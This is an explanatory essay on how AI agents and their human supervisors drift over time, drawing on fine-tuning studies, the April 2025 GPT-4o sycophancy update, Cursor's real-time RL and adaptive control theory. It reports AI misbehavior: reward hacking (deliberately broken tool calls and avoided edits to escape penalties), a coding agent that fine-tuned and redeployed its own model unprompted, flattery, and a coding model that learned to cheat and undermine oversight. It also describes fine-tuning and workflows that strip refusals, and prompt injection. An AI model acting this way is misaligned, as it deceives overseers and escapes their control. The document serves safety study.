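In principle S could also rise, but harmless training examples usually show the model attempting the task. Suppose a model attempts a request with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where the score s is b + 3 for harmless requests and b − 3 for harmful ones. Training on harmless tasks raises b, the model's general readiness to attempt requests.

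| b | Harmless requests attempted | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 98% | 88% |
| 2 | 99% | 73% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 50% |

An engineer who tested only harmless requests would see a gain of less than five percentage points and miss that the model had lost nearly half its refusals. Real networks have many more ways to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so training them does not necessarily have this effect. But in 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (not the group that developed DeepSTPA) reported that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's safety even when users did not intend it.

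### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, a result they called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. One model, trained only on incorrect advice about cars, suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when a user asked for ten ways to get money quickly. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, so people screening training data by eye may miss the more harmful examples.

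Reinforcement learning also produced the effect. When the researchers rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers, it became more misaligned as training went on. A reward is a single number per answer, so it contains much less information than a written example. The researchers therefore inferred that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

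They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. Of 2.1 million features, ten most strongly controlled the misbehavior, including one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it suppressed the malice in the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and linked them to web pages about villains and domination. On this account, the fine-tuning strengthens a character that the model had already picked up from ordinary text, rather than teaching it malice.

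Fine-tuning can have a large effect on a model's behavior, and the effect varies by question. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterward.

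Most of these experiments used deliberately incorrect data. Suppose the refund shop instead fine-tunes its agent on its best-rated chats, and some of those contain wrongful refunds. Wang and colleagues found that the damage from mixed data depends on the share of bad examples, and that data written by people caused broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. The shop's agent is therefore unlikely to become broadly misaligned. Their test on real coding tasks, in which a model learned to cheat for reward, is a closer parallel. That model did not become broadly misaligned either, but it deceived and undermined oversight more often.

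Emergent misalignment was also easy to reverse in their experiments. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 200 harmless examples removed it completely.

### Self-training without bad examples

Absolute-Zero is a self-training system in which one model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them, and software checks the solutions by running the code. Shao and colleagues tested four Absolute-Zero models and their starting models on harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of safe responses, or of refusals in the last column, before and after self-training.

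| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen (refusals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Base, 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 Base, 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

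The models became less safe in all 14 comparisons, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. They almost stopped refusing to write malicious code, which makes sense if training most weakens the caution closest to the practiced task. However, these models were not very safe to begin with, and a base model has not yet been trained to act as an assistant, so the results may not carry over to a product with much stronger safety training.

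Shao and colleagues ran the self-training for 200 steps on two of the 7B models and, every ten steps, tested them on HarmBench's 400 harmful requests. Safety showed a clear, gradual decline. The published curves are smoothed, so they are better evidence of the overall direction than of harm at every step.

Additional safety training afterward raised the smaller base model's score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still short of the original 64.0%. The model at OpenAI recovered much more after 200 harmless examples. One possible reason is that self-training leaves no single feature to switch off, but nobody has compared the two cases directly.

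The same group tested SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer through tasks that get harder as it improves. Before this training, it refused to put a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten people on social media. Afterward, it opened the editing software and inserted the picture. It completed an unsafe action in 39.5% of 140 risky cases before training and 55.3% after. On phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, the share rose from 18.2% to 71.4%.

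The figures from Shao and colleagues show that the agent lost much of its caution about phishing sites, though they describe the loss as complete. The numbers of cases were probably small and unequal, since 18.2% could be 2 of 11 and 71.4% could be 5 of 7. In tests with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, unsafe completions fell from 44.4% to 12.5%. Greater competence may account for part of the overall rise, as it did in the household tests of memory, but it cannot explain the video, because the agent had understood that request and refused it.

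### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* came out within days and said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on May 2 and described the training. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial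 by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

This resembles the pattern Rasmussen described. The thumbs ratings acted as a gradient toward agreeable answers, and the main signal acted as a counter-gradient. Several people's separate improvements diluted the main signal until it was too weak to offset the ratings, much as separate decisions about weight and docking combined on the *Herald of Free Enterprise*.

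OpenAI had tested the update before release, and its standard evaluations looked good. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of its deployment tests measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but the company had favorable test results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

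A good result in the A/B test was particularly weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong. OpenAI says such tests rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the update had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings. Behavior that the reward encourages will tend to score well on a test that measures nearly the same thing.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The recovery was fairly quick because OpenAI knew exactly when the model had changed and still had the old weights, but it could not take back the advice people had already received.

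### Tools that agents write or download

Shao and colleagues also tested tools that agents write for themselves, using 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and the agent could write and keep a tool for it. The second was similar but risky. For example, the next archive might contain a file whose path leads out of the folder, so that unpacking it overwrites a system file.

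Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. The tool was flawed in 34.5% of cases. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, usually by leaving out a check.

Like Leveson's valve, a tool that is safe in one system can be dangerous in another. In one constructed case, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from a customer database. It later used the tool on medical records, where the tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

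The experiment had no comparison with agents that wrote fresh code each time, so it does not show that reusing tools made the agents less safe. The instructions also encouraged the agent to make tools by saying it would be rewarded for creating helpful ones, and they promised a million dollars for a correct solution. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also had the best score.

Shao and colleagues tested tools from outside sources by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, which gave them 371 samples, and asking six models to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model, Qwen3-235B, refused 7.28% of the samples, while GPT-4o refused only one (0.27%). The researchers had told the models to rely mainly on each project's description and to use the code only for reference. When they added an instruction to assess safety first, the refusal rate rose from 7.28%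 to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.70% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though each model still let nearly a third of the samples through. So the models could detect much of the malicious code but did not look for it unless told to.

Outside tools also pose a danger in practice. In fall 2026, a malicious copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, appeared in the marketplace that supplies add-ons for the code editor Cursor. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to an access key that another company had exposed. Few customers were affected. But an agent that downloads its own tools also depends on such marketplaces, where a tool's familiar name doesn't prove who published it.

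### A workflow that filters out refusals

Shao and colleagues studied automatic workflow search with AFlow, a system that starts with a single step that writes an answer, tries variations, and keeps those that score well. They ran it for 20 rounds on ordinary programming problems with Qwen2.5-72B. The best workflow wrote three answers independently and then selected one.

On the RedCode-Gen requests for malicious code, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6% and the rate of successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, even though nothing about the change looks dangerous. The selection step favored detailed answers, and working malware has more detail than a refusal.

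A rough calculation suggests that selection could account for most of the drop. If each answer is a refusal with probability 0.363, independently of the others, and the selecting step picks a refusal only when all three answers are refusals, the workflow refuses with probability

0.363³ ≈ 0.048

or 4.8%, close to the measured 5.6%. The close match is partly luck, because answers to the same request are not really independent. A model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again, which would leave more refusals for the workflow to return. Still, the model's own willingness to refuse need not have changed at all. A test of the model by itself would then have found nothing wrong.

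Adding a safety instruction to the selection step raised refusals only to 13.1%. The equivalent for the refund shop would be a workflow that drafts three replies and sends the one a customer would probably rate highest. If any of the three offered a refund, the customer would probably get the refund.

### How often products change

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in its first year, or about one every ten weeks. Some products now change much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on its users' behavior. The company collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs a set of tests, and releases the result. A cycle takes about five hours, so Composer can change several times a day. Cursor had already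 used the method for Tab, its code-completion feature.

An A/B test showed modest but useful gains. Composer's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Training on real use also produced two kinds of reward hacking. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written, and the share of replies containing edits began to drop steeply. Engineers noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

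Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in real use than in simulation, because real users complain when their work doesn't get done. This holds for coding up to a point. A user will notice a missing edit, but a security flaw can stay in the code for months and count as a success all that time. The argument mostly fails in the refund shop, because a customer who wrongly received a refund has no reason to complain.

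Composer also changes through ordinary version releases. In May 2026, Cursor released Composer 2.5, which changed the model's communication style and how much effort it puts into a task. Cursor said existing benchmarks do not capture these qualities well, and OpenAI's tests had missed a similar change.

A version release and a long series of small updates call for different tests. After a release, everyone gets the new behavior at once, and the harm can be widespread within hours. But the old and new versions can be compared directly, and a test of the right behavior can reveal a large difference. Under continual training, each difference may be too small to see. Suppose a model loses 4.5 percentage points on HarmBench, the same loss as the smaller base model, but spread equally over twenty updates. Each update lowers the score by about 0.2 points, or roughly one answer in 400. A company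 that compares every version with the one before it and tolerates a drop of one point will approve all twenty, much as Alaska Airlines accepted each longer greasing interval. Comparing each version with a fixed reference, such as the model the company originally approved, would reveal the loss.

All of this assumes that someone knows an update has happened. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent did routine maintenance on an application that ran on the same open-weight model as the agent. Without being told to, the agent fine-tuned that model and replaced it with the new version, which also changed future copies of itself. Irregular found that such training can remove a model's learned refusals. The agent needed access to the weights, training tools and a way to deploy the result,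 which the refund agent would not normally have. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) goes further by having models edit their weights directly.

But the shop's supplier has all three. If it updated the refund agent's model as often as Cursor can update Composer, the model could change more than 400 times between the supervisor's approval in March and the end of June. Each weekly report would then combine decisions made by more than thirty versions.

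## How the people supervising an agent drift as well

An agent that has lost some of its caution may do little harm while a careful supervisor checks its decisions. But supervisors are controllers too, and they can meet the same four conditions for drift. They can check a case thoroughly or quickly, and thorough checks take more effort. They see right away how much time a quick check saves, but a mistaken approval usually looks like any other.

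### A process model from March

The supervisor of the shop's refund agent has a process model of the agent, a set of expectations about which cases it handles well and which need a closer look. People form such expectations through repeated use. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes what happens to them when the system changes. A doctor enters a patient's data into a diagnostic system and gets one diagnosis. After an update, the doctor enters identical data for another patient and gets a different one. The newer diagnosis is not necessarily better, and the doctor cannot tell how or why the system's reasoning changed, a problem Hatherley calls update opacity.

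Hatherley cites a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that updates to a machine-learning system sharply reduced the accuracy of people working with it until they learned how the new version behaved. The refund agent's supervisor may never learn this, because the agent's memory can change after every chat and customers who wrongly receive refunds do not complain. *Update Opacity* (2026) adds that changes to an interface or to the software a system depends on can have the same effect. The user's mental model "remains anchored to an earlier system state", which makes this a case of asynchronous evolution in which the system changes and the supervisor does not.

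Supervisors do not always correct their beliefs about an agent when they see evidence that it has changed. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes several ways feedback can fail. People may not change their beliefs, may change them too little, or may change them but rely on the system as before. A supervisor who discovers a wrongful refund might dismiss it as a fluke, or might trust the agent less but still approve the next fifty requests because those requests are waiting.

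### How approval becomes routine

Suppose the supervisor must approve each refund before the shop pays it, and the agent proposes 1,000 refunds a month. In March, the supervisor reads the chat and the order record for each one, which takes three minutes a case, or 50 hours a month. By May, after the agent has made hundreds of correct decisions, the supervisor reads only its one-line summary, which takes 20 seconds a case, or under six hours a month. Management notices the free time and assigns other work, so the supervisor no longer has time to spend three minutes on each case.

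The supervisor's confidence is partly justified. An agent that made mistakes in 1% of cases would have only a 5% chance of getting through 300 careful checks without a mistake. But those checks tested the agent as it was in March and April. The months without a visible failure also include the time since May, when the supervisor has not checked closely enough to find most mistakes.

### Normalization of deviance

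Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance in her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* defines it as the process by which departures from norms, such as safety protocols, become ingrained in an organization. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to erode them, but it did on several flights before the accident. Engineers looked for the cause after each of these flights and tried to fix it. The shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to see the erosion as an acceptable risk.

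At each review, NASA compared the latest damage with what it had accepted at the previous review. The original design allowed no erosion, but NASA gradually stopped comparing the damage with that standard. It therefore accepted more and more damage without deciding to lower its standards.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* describes how officials justified flying after gas eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so the officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked.

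The rules for the shuttle's main engines weakened in a similar way. Originally, two sample engines each had to run without failure for twice as long as the engine under review would run. Engineers then found cracked turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and the limit for the blades became 1,375 seconds, which left no margin. Finally, officials argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. The refund shop could do the same by counting only the wrongful refunds that its accountants query.

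Feynman compared relying on past flights to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Vaughan, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, wrote that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'", because engineering analysis and successful missions had convinced people that it was safe to fly. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Feynman was judging the evidence and Vaughan was explaining what people believed. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* summarizes Vaughan's finding that nobody broke a rule and that people made the decision by conforming to the organization's norms. By the same reasoning, a supervisor can drift without being lazy or reckless, for instance by approving refunds as quickly as everyone else in the office.

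The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI products in an essay that Willison (2025) quoted on a blog. Rehberger's main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. Companies increasingly let agents act on such text. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, and the companies reduce human oversight because "it worked last time". Rehberger says they mistake the absence of a successful attack for robust security.

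In one respect, the AI companies have less warning than NASA did, because the O-rings came back visibly damaged, while an agent that nobody has attacked shows no sign of weakness. Feynman noted that a run of perfect flights shows only that the chance of failure per flight is probably lower than one divided by the number of flights. Even that inference fails for attacks, because attackers choose when to strike and may wait until an agent controls something worth stealing. Rehberger's essay relies on examples and does not measure how much oversight has declined.

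### What people do as they gain experience

Three sets of data show how supervision changes with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, which at the time asked the user to approve each action by default. The study compared people who had completed about 750 sessions with newer users, who had completed fewer than 50, or around ten in the comparison of interruptions.

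*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The study covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025 and compared each person's earliest reviews with their latest.

For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. It recorded whether the tester approved the command but never let it run.

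| Measure | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |
| Reviews that approve an agent's code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Comments on specific lines of code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Dangerous commands that testers refused | about 17% | about 5% |

The testers' results are the clearest evidence of inattention, because the dangerous commands were ones they clearly should have refused. Overall, they refused only 13.6% of them. A command counted as late if it came after at least 50 earlier requests in the same session, so attention can fade within hours as well as over months. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late results come from different people.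 Anthropic was also announcing an automated check to replace manual approval, and poor human results supported that change.

The code reviews come from real work, but they are harder to interpret. If the agents had improved, reviewers would have been right to approve more, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They did find that approval followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, and that approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. They also argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept commenting as much as before. That argument is weaker than it looks, because good code needs fewer comments and a reviewer who approves a change usually has less to say about it.

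People also report becoming less careful. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 31.8% said they step back after an agent has performed reliably. One interviewee described getting so many similar requests that "I stopped caring". Yet 73% of survey respondents believed they fully understood what their agents did.

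Some of an agent's requests for approval give people little reason to read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do to the user's files (some reports involved both). A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains.

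### When it is reasonable to relax

If an agent has become more reliable, a supervisor who still checks every action is wasting time. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, reports that people who knew the subject of their task well let the agent take about 12 actions per prompt, compared with 5 for novices, and succeeded more often. Delegation can therefore reflect good judgment, although knowing a subject is different from having used an agent for a long time.

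The rise in interruptions suggests that many experienced users stop approving each step and watch for trouble. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this as oversight changing form rather than disappearing. Similarly, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Most individual actions are harmless, so it makes sense for users to focus on the plan.

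This benign reading probably fits many programmers, but it fits the refund shop poorly. A programmer can often stop an agent halfway and undo its work, whereas a refund takes seconds and may be impossible to recover. The supervisor also has to notice a problem before interrupting. They would be judging chats by expectations formed in March, and could miss a wrongful refund because the chat looks like good service.

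### Why the two drifts compound

The shop's protection depends on both the agent's caution and the supervisor's attention. Let N be the number of refund requests, a the share for which the agent proposes a wrongful refund, and d the share of those that the supervisor catches. Then

wrongful refunds paid = N × a × (1 − d)

Suppose that between March and June, a rises from 0.5% to 2% and d falls from 80% to 20%. For 1,000 requests a month, the results are:

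| Agent | Supervisor | Wrongful refunds proposed | Caught | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in March | As in March | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| As in June | As in March | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| As in March | As in June | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| As in June | As in June | 20 | 4 | 16 |

Either change alone would multiply the losses by four, and together they multiply them by sixteen. The supervisor knows only how many wrongful refunds were caught, which is four in both months, so the agent appears unchanged. The agent is no better informed, because it receives the same approval whether or not the supervisor read the case. As in other systems with defense in depth, each layer makes it hard to see that the other has declined.

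The two drifts may also drive each other. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. A tired supervisor tends to approve whatever sounds fluent. If developers count those approvals as successes, training will favor confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careless approval even easier. The paper presents this loop as a possibility and does not measure it. But some products, such as Cursor's Composer, already train on their users' reactions, which the loop requires.

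They also expect supervisors to lose the skills they need. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as machines do more, so they are less prepared when they have to step in. A supervisor who has not judged a difficult return since March may judge the next one badly, even when the agent asks for help.

One remedy Mitchell and colleagues suggest is to plant known errors among the agent's decisions and count how many the supervisor catches, which would separate warranted trust from inattention. If the shop planted 20 ineligible refunds a month and blocked their payment, the supervisor in the example would catch about 16 in March and 4 in June. The supervisor must not be able to tell which cases are planted. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge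 performance.

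## When an engineered adaptive controller stays stable and when it fails

Since the 1950s, control engineers have built controllers that adjust themselves, originally for autopilots that had to work over a wide range of speeds and altitudes. They can prove that the process will settle under some of these adaptive controllers. The proofs depend on exact assumptions about the process, and even a small departure from those assumptions can make a controller drift until it loses control.

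### A controller with one adjustable number

Suppose a process, which control engineers call the plant, has one measured quantity x that should be zero, such as the deviation of a temperature from its target. Left alone, the deviation grows at the rate ax, and the engineers know only the form of this law, not the number a. The controller adds a command u:

x′ = ax + u

(Here a prime means a rate of change.) The control law is u = −θx, so the controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation, and θ is called the gain. A gain larger than a makes the deviation shrink. Since the engineers don't know a, they let the controller raise the gain for as long as any deviation lasts:

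θ′ = γx²

The number γ sets the speed of adaptation. To show that this update rule works, engineers use a method named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. They look for a quantity that behaves like energy, in that it is never negative and never increases. Here it is

V = x²/2 + (θ − a − k)²/(2γ)

where k is any positive number. Its rate of change is

V′ = (a − θ)x² + (θ − a − k)x² = −kx²

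The unknown a cancels. Since V never rises, x and θ stay bounded. V can fall by only a finite amount in total, so x must go to zero. This holds for any a, any positive γ and any starting point.

The proof does not show that the controller learns a. The gain only rises, and it stops when the deviation disappears. With a = 1, γ = 10 and an initial gain of zero, the gain ends at 2.05 if the deviation starts at 0.1, and at 4.32 if it starts at 1. Both gains control the plant, but neither shows that a is 1. The proof assumes that nothing else pushes on x and that commands take effect instantly.

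### How a small disturbance makes the gain drift

Now add a constant disturbance d, such as a draft from a window, so that x′ = ax + u + d. The deviation no longer goes to zero. At any gain above a, it settles near d/(θ − a), and because it never disappears, the gain never stops rising:

θ′ ≈ γd²/(θ − a)², which gives (θ − a)³ ≈ 3γd²t

This is parameter drift. The gain rises without limit, though ever more slowly, while the visible error shrinks.

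In the ideal plant a high gain does no harm, but real valves and motors take time to respond. Suppose the command passes through two actuator lags of 0.1 seconds each, and a = 1. For a fixed gain, the roots of this equation determine whether deviations die out:

(s − 1)(0.1s + 1)² + θ = 0.01s³ + 0.19s² + 0.8s + (θ − 1) = 0

By the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, a standard stability test, they die out only if θ is above 1 and 0.19 × 0.8 is greater than 0.01(θ − 1), so θ must be between 1 and 16.2. At higher gains, each correction arrives so late that it adds to the next swing, and x oscillates about once every 0.7 seconds with growing amplitude.

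With γ = 10 and d = 0.5, the formula becomes (θ − 1)³ ≈ 7.5t. The gain reaches 16.2 after roughly 470 seconds, when 7.5t is 15.2³, or about 3,512. The last column of the table is the gain margin, the factor by which the gain could still rise before the loop became unstable.

| Time | Gain θ | Deviation x | Gain margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 5.2 | 0.119 | 3.1 |
| 50 s | 8.2 | 0.069 | 2.0 |
| 100 s | 10.1 | 0.055 | 1.6 |
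| 200 s | 12.4 | 0.044 | 1.3 |
| 400 s | 15.4 | 0.035 | 1.05 |
| 468 s | 16.2 | 0.033 | 1.0 |

The controller performs best just before it fails. An operator who watched only the deviation would see steady improvement for almost eight minutes. Oscillations then start small, but they increase x², so the gain rises faster and makes the oscillations grow faster. The gain cannot decrease because x² is never negative.

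Dydek (2007) revisits the MH-96 controller of the X-15 research aircraft in the thesis *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*. Dydek points out that gain margins do not strictly apply while a controller is adapting. They are a good approximation here only because the gain changes so slowly.

As with the jackscrew on Alaska Airlines flight 261, the feedback improves with each step but does not show the distance to the boundary. A smaller disturbance d only delays the failure. The time to reach the limit is proportional to 1/d², so with d = 0.05 it would take 13 hours, and the controller would work very well throughout a one-hour test.

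### The MIT rule and the Rohrs counterexample

Engineers learned about such failures gradually. In 1958, Whitaker and colleagues published an update rule that became known as the MIT rule. It compares the plant's output with that of a reference model, a calculation of how the plant ought to respond. If e is the difference, the rule is

θ′ = −γe · ∂e/∂θ

The MIT rule adjusts a controller's parameters by gradient descent while the controller operates. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) recounts that the rule could make a system unstable, especially when the lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameters was long enough. By the time a correction takes effect, the error may have changed sign, in which case the correction makes it worse.

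Annaswamy and Fradkov note that the MIT rule accounts only for the performance error. V above also contains the parameter error, (θ − a − k)², and the two parts have to balance for the proof to work. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers therefore began to derive update rules from a Lyapunov function instead of choosing a plausible rule without proof that it was stable.

By 1980, researchers had proved that a wide class of adaptive controllers was stable. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues showed in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983) that these proofs assumed more precise knowledge of the plant than designers have. Every physical system has unmodeled dynamics, fast behavior that the designer's equations leave out, like the actuator lags in the example. The paper's test plant had a main response with a time constant of one second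 and an unmodeled part about fifteen times as fast.

In simulations, the controller became unstable when the target signal included an oscillation at 16.1 radians per second, the frequency at which the plant's output lags its input by half a cycle. It stabilized when the oscillation was at 8 radians per second. But when the target was constant and a disturbance at 8 radians per second was added, the output seemed to settle while a parameter drifted until control failed.

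One of their runs is close to the worked example. The target was zero, the disturbance was constant, and the output stayed settled with a small error for a long time while the gain grew. They found that the time to instability varies inversely with the square of the disturbance remaining in the output. They concluded that the existing algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs".

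That conclusion was fair for the algorithms they tested but too broad for adaptive control as a whole. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, describes the Rohrs counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms, and treats it as one of several failures that theorists have since explained and can avoid. *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* had already distinguished five kinds of instability, including parameter drift, and given conditions under which a modified controller avoids all five. This guarantee covers a large region of starting points, but not all of them.

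### Bursting and persistent excitation

Some adaptive controllers fail, recover and fail again, which engineers call bursting. Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* gives a small example in which a controller estimates how strongly each output depends on the previous one. The true value is 1.5, but the controller's model leaves out a constant push on the plant. With a target of 1 and a push of 0.9, the output settles exactly on target even though the estimate settles at 2.4, far from the true value.

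If the push is slightly larger, above about 0.95, this resting point becomes unstable. The output stays near the target for a while, swings widely, and returns. During the swings, the plant's own behavior affects the data more than the constant push does, so the estimate moves back toward its true value. When the output becomes quiet again, the estimate returns to the wrong value.

A learning controller gets little information while a process runs steadily. Engineers can be sure that its parameter estimates will converge to the true values only if there is persistent excitation, which means that the signals keep varying in enough different ways that only the true parameters fit the data. A constant target doesn't provide this variation, and deliberately changing the target to create it disturbs a process that people want to keep steady. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described this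 conflict in 1960 as dual control, in which a good command must both probe the process and handle it cautiously.

For the refund agent, quiet operation means handling ordinary returns. Test cases of unusual returns with known answers would provide some excitation without risking real money.

### Leakage, dead zones and projection

The simplest repair for parameter drift is leakage, which constantly pulls the gain back toward zero. In the worked example, the update rule becomes

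θ′ = γx² − 0.1θ

The gain stops changing when the two terms balance, which requires (θ − 1)²θ = 25, or θ ≈ 3.6. This is far below the limit of 16.2. The deviation settles at 0.19, nearly six times its value just before the original controller failed.

Leakage has a drawback even without a disturbance. The original rule would bring the deviation to zero, but with leakage the gain falls until it is only just enough, and the deviation settles at 0.1. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare such repairs to regularization in machine learning, which helps keep a network's weights small.

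Engineers can instead use a dead zone, which switches off adaptation when the error is small enough that a disturbance could have caused it. If the controller adapts only while x is above 0.1, the gain stops at 6 after about 17 seconds. But the engineers must know how large disturbances can be. With d = 2, x would not fall to 0.1 until the gain reached 21, well past the limit.

Projection stops the gain at the edge of a permitted set, such as the range from 0 to 10. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues proved in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) that projection keeps a one-variable adaptive system bounded, for any target signal, under a class of unmodeled dynamics that includes the Rohrs plant. Many earlier answers to Rohrs worked only near a particular operating point or needed persistent excitation.

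| Update rule in the example | Final gain | Final deviation | What engineers must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Passes 16.2 | 0.033 at the limit | That the model is exact |
| Leakage at rate 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.19 | A leak rate strong enough for the likely disturbances |
| Dead zone of 0.1 | 6 | 0.1 | The largest disturbance |
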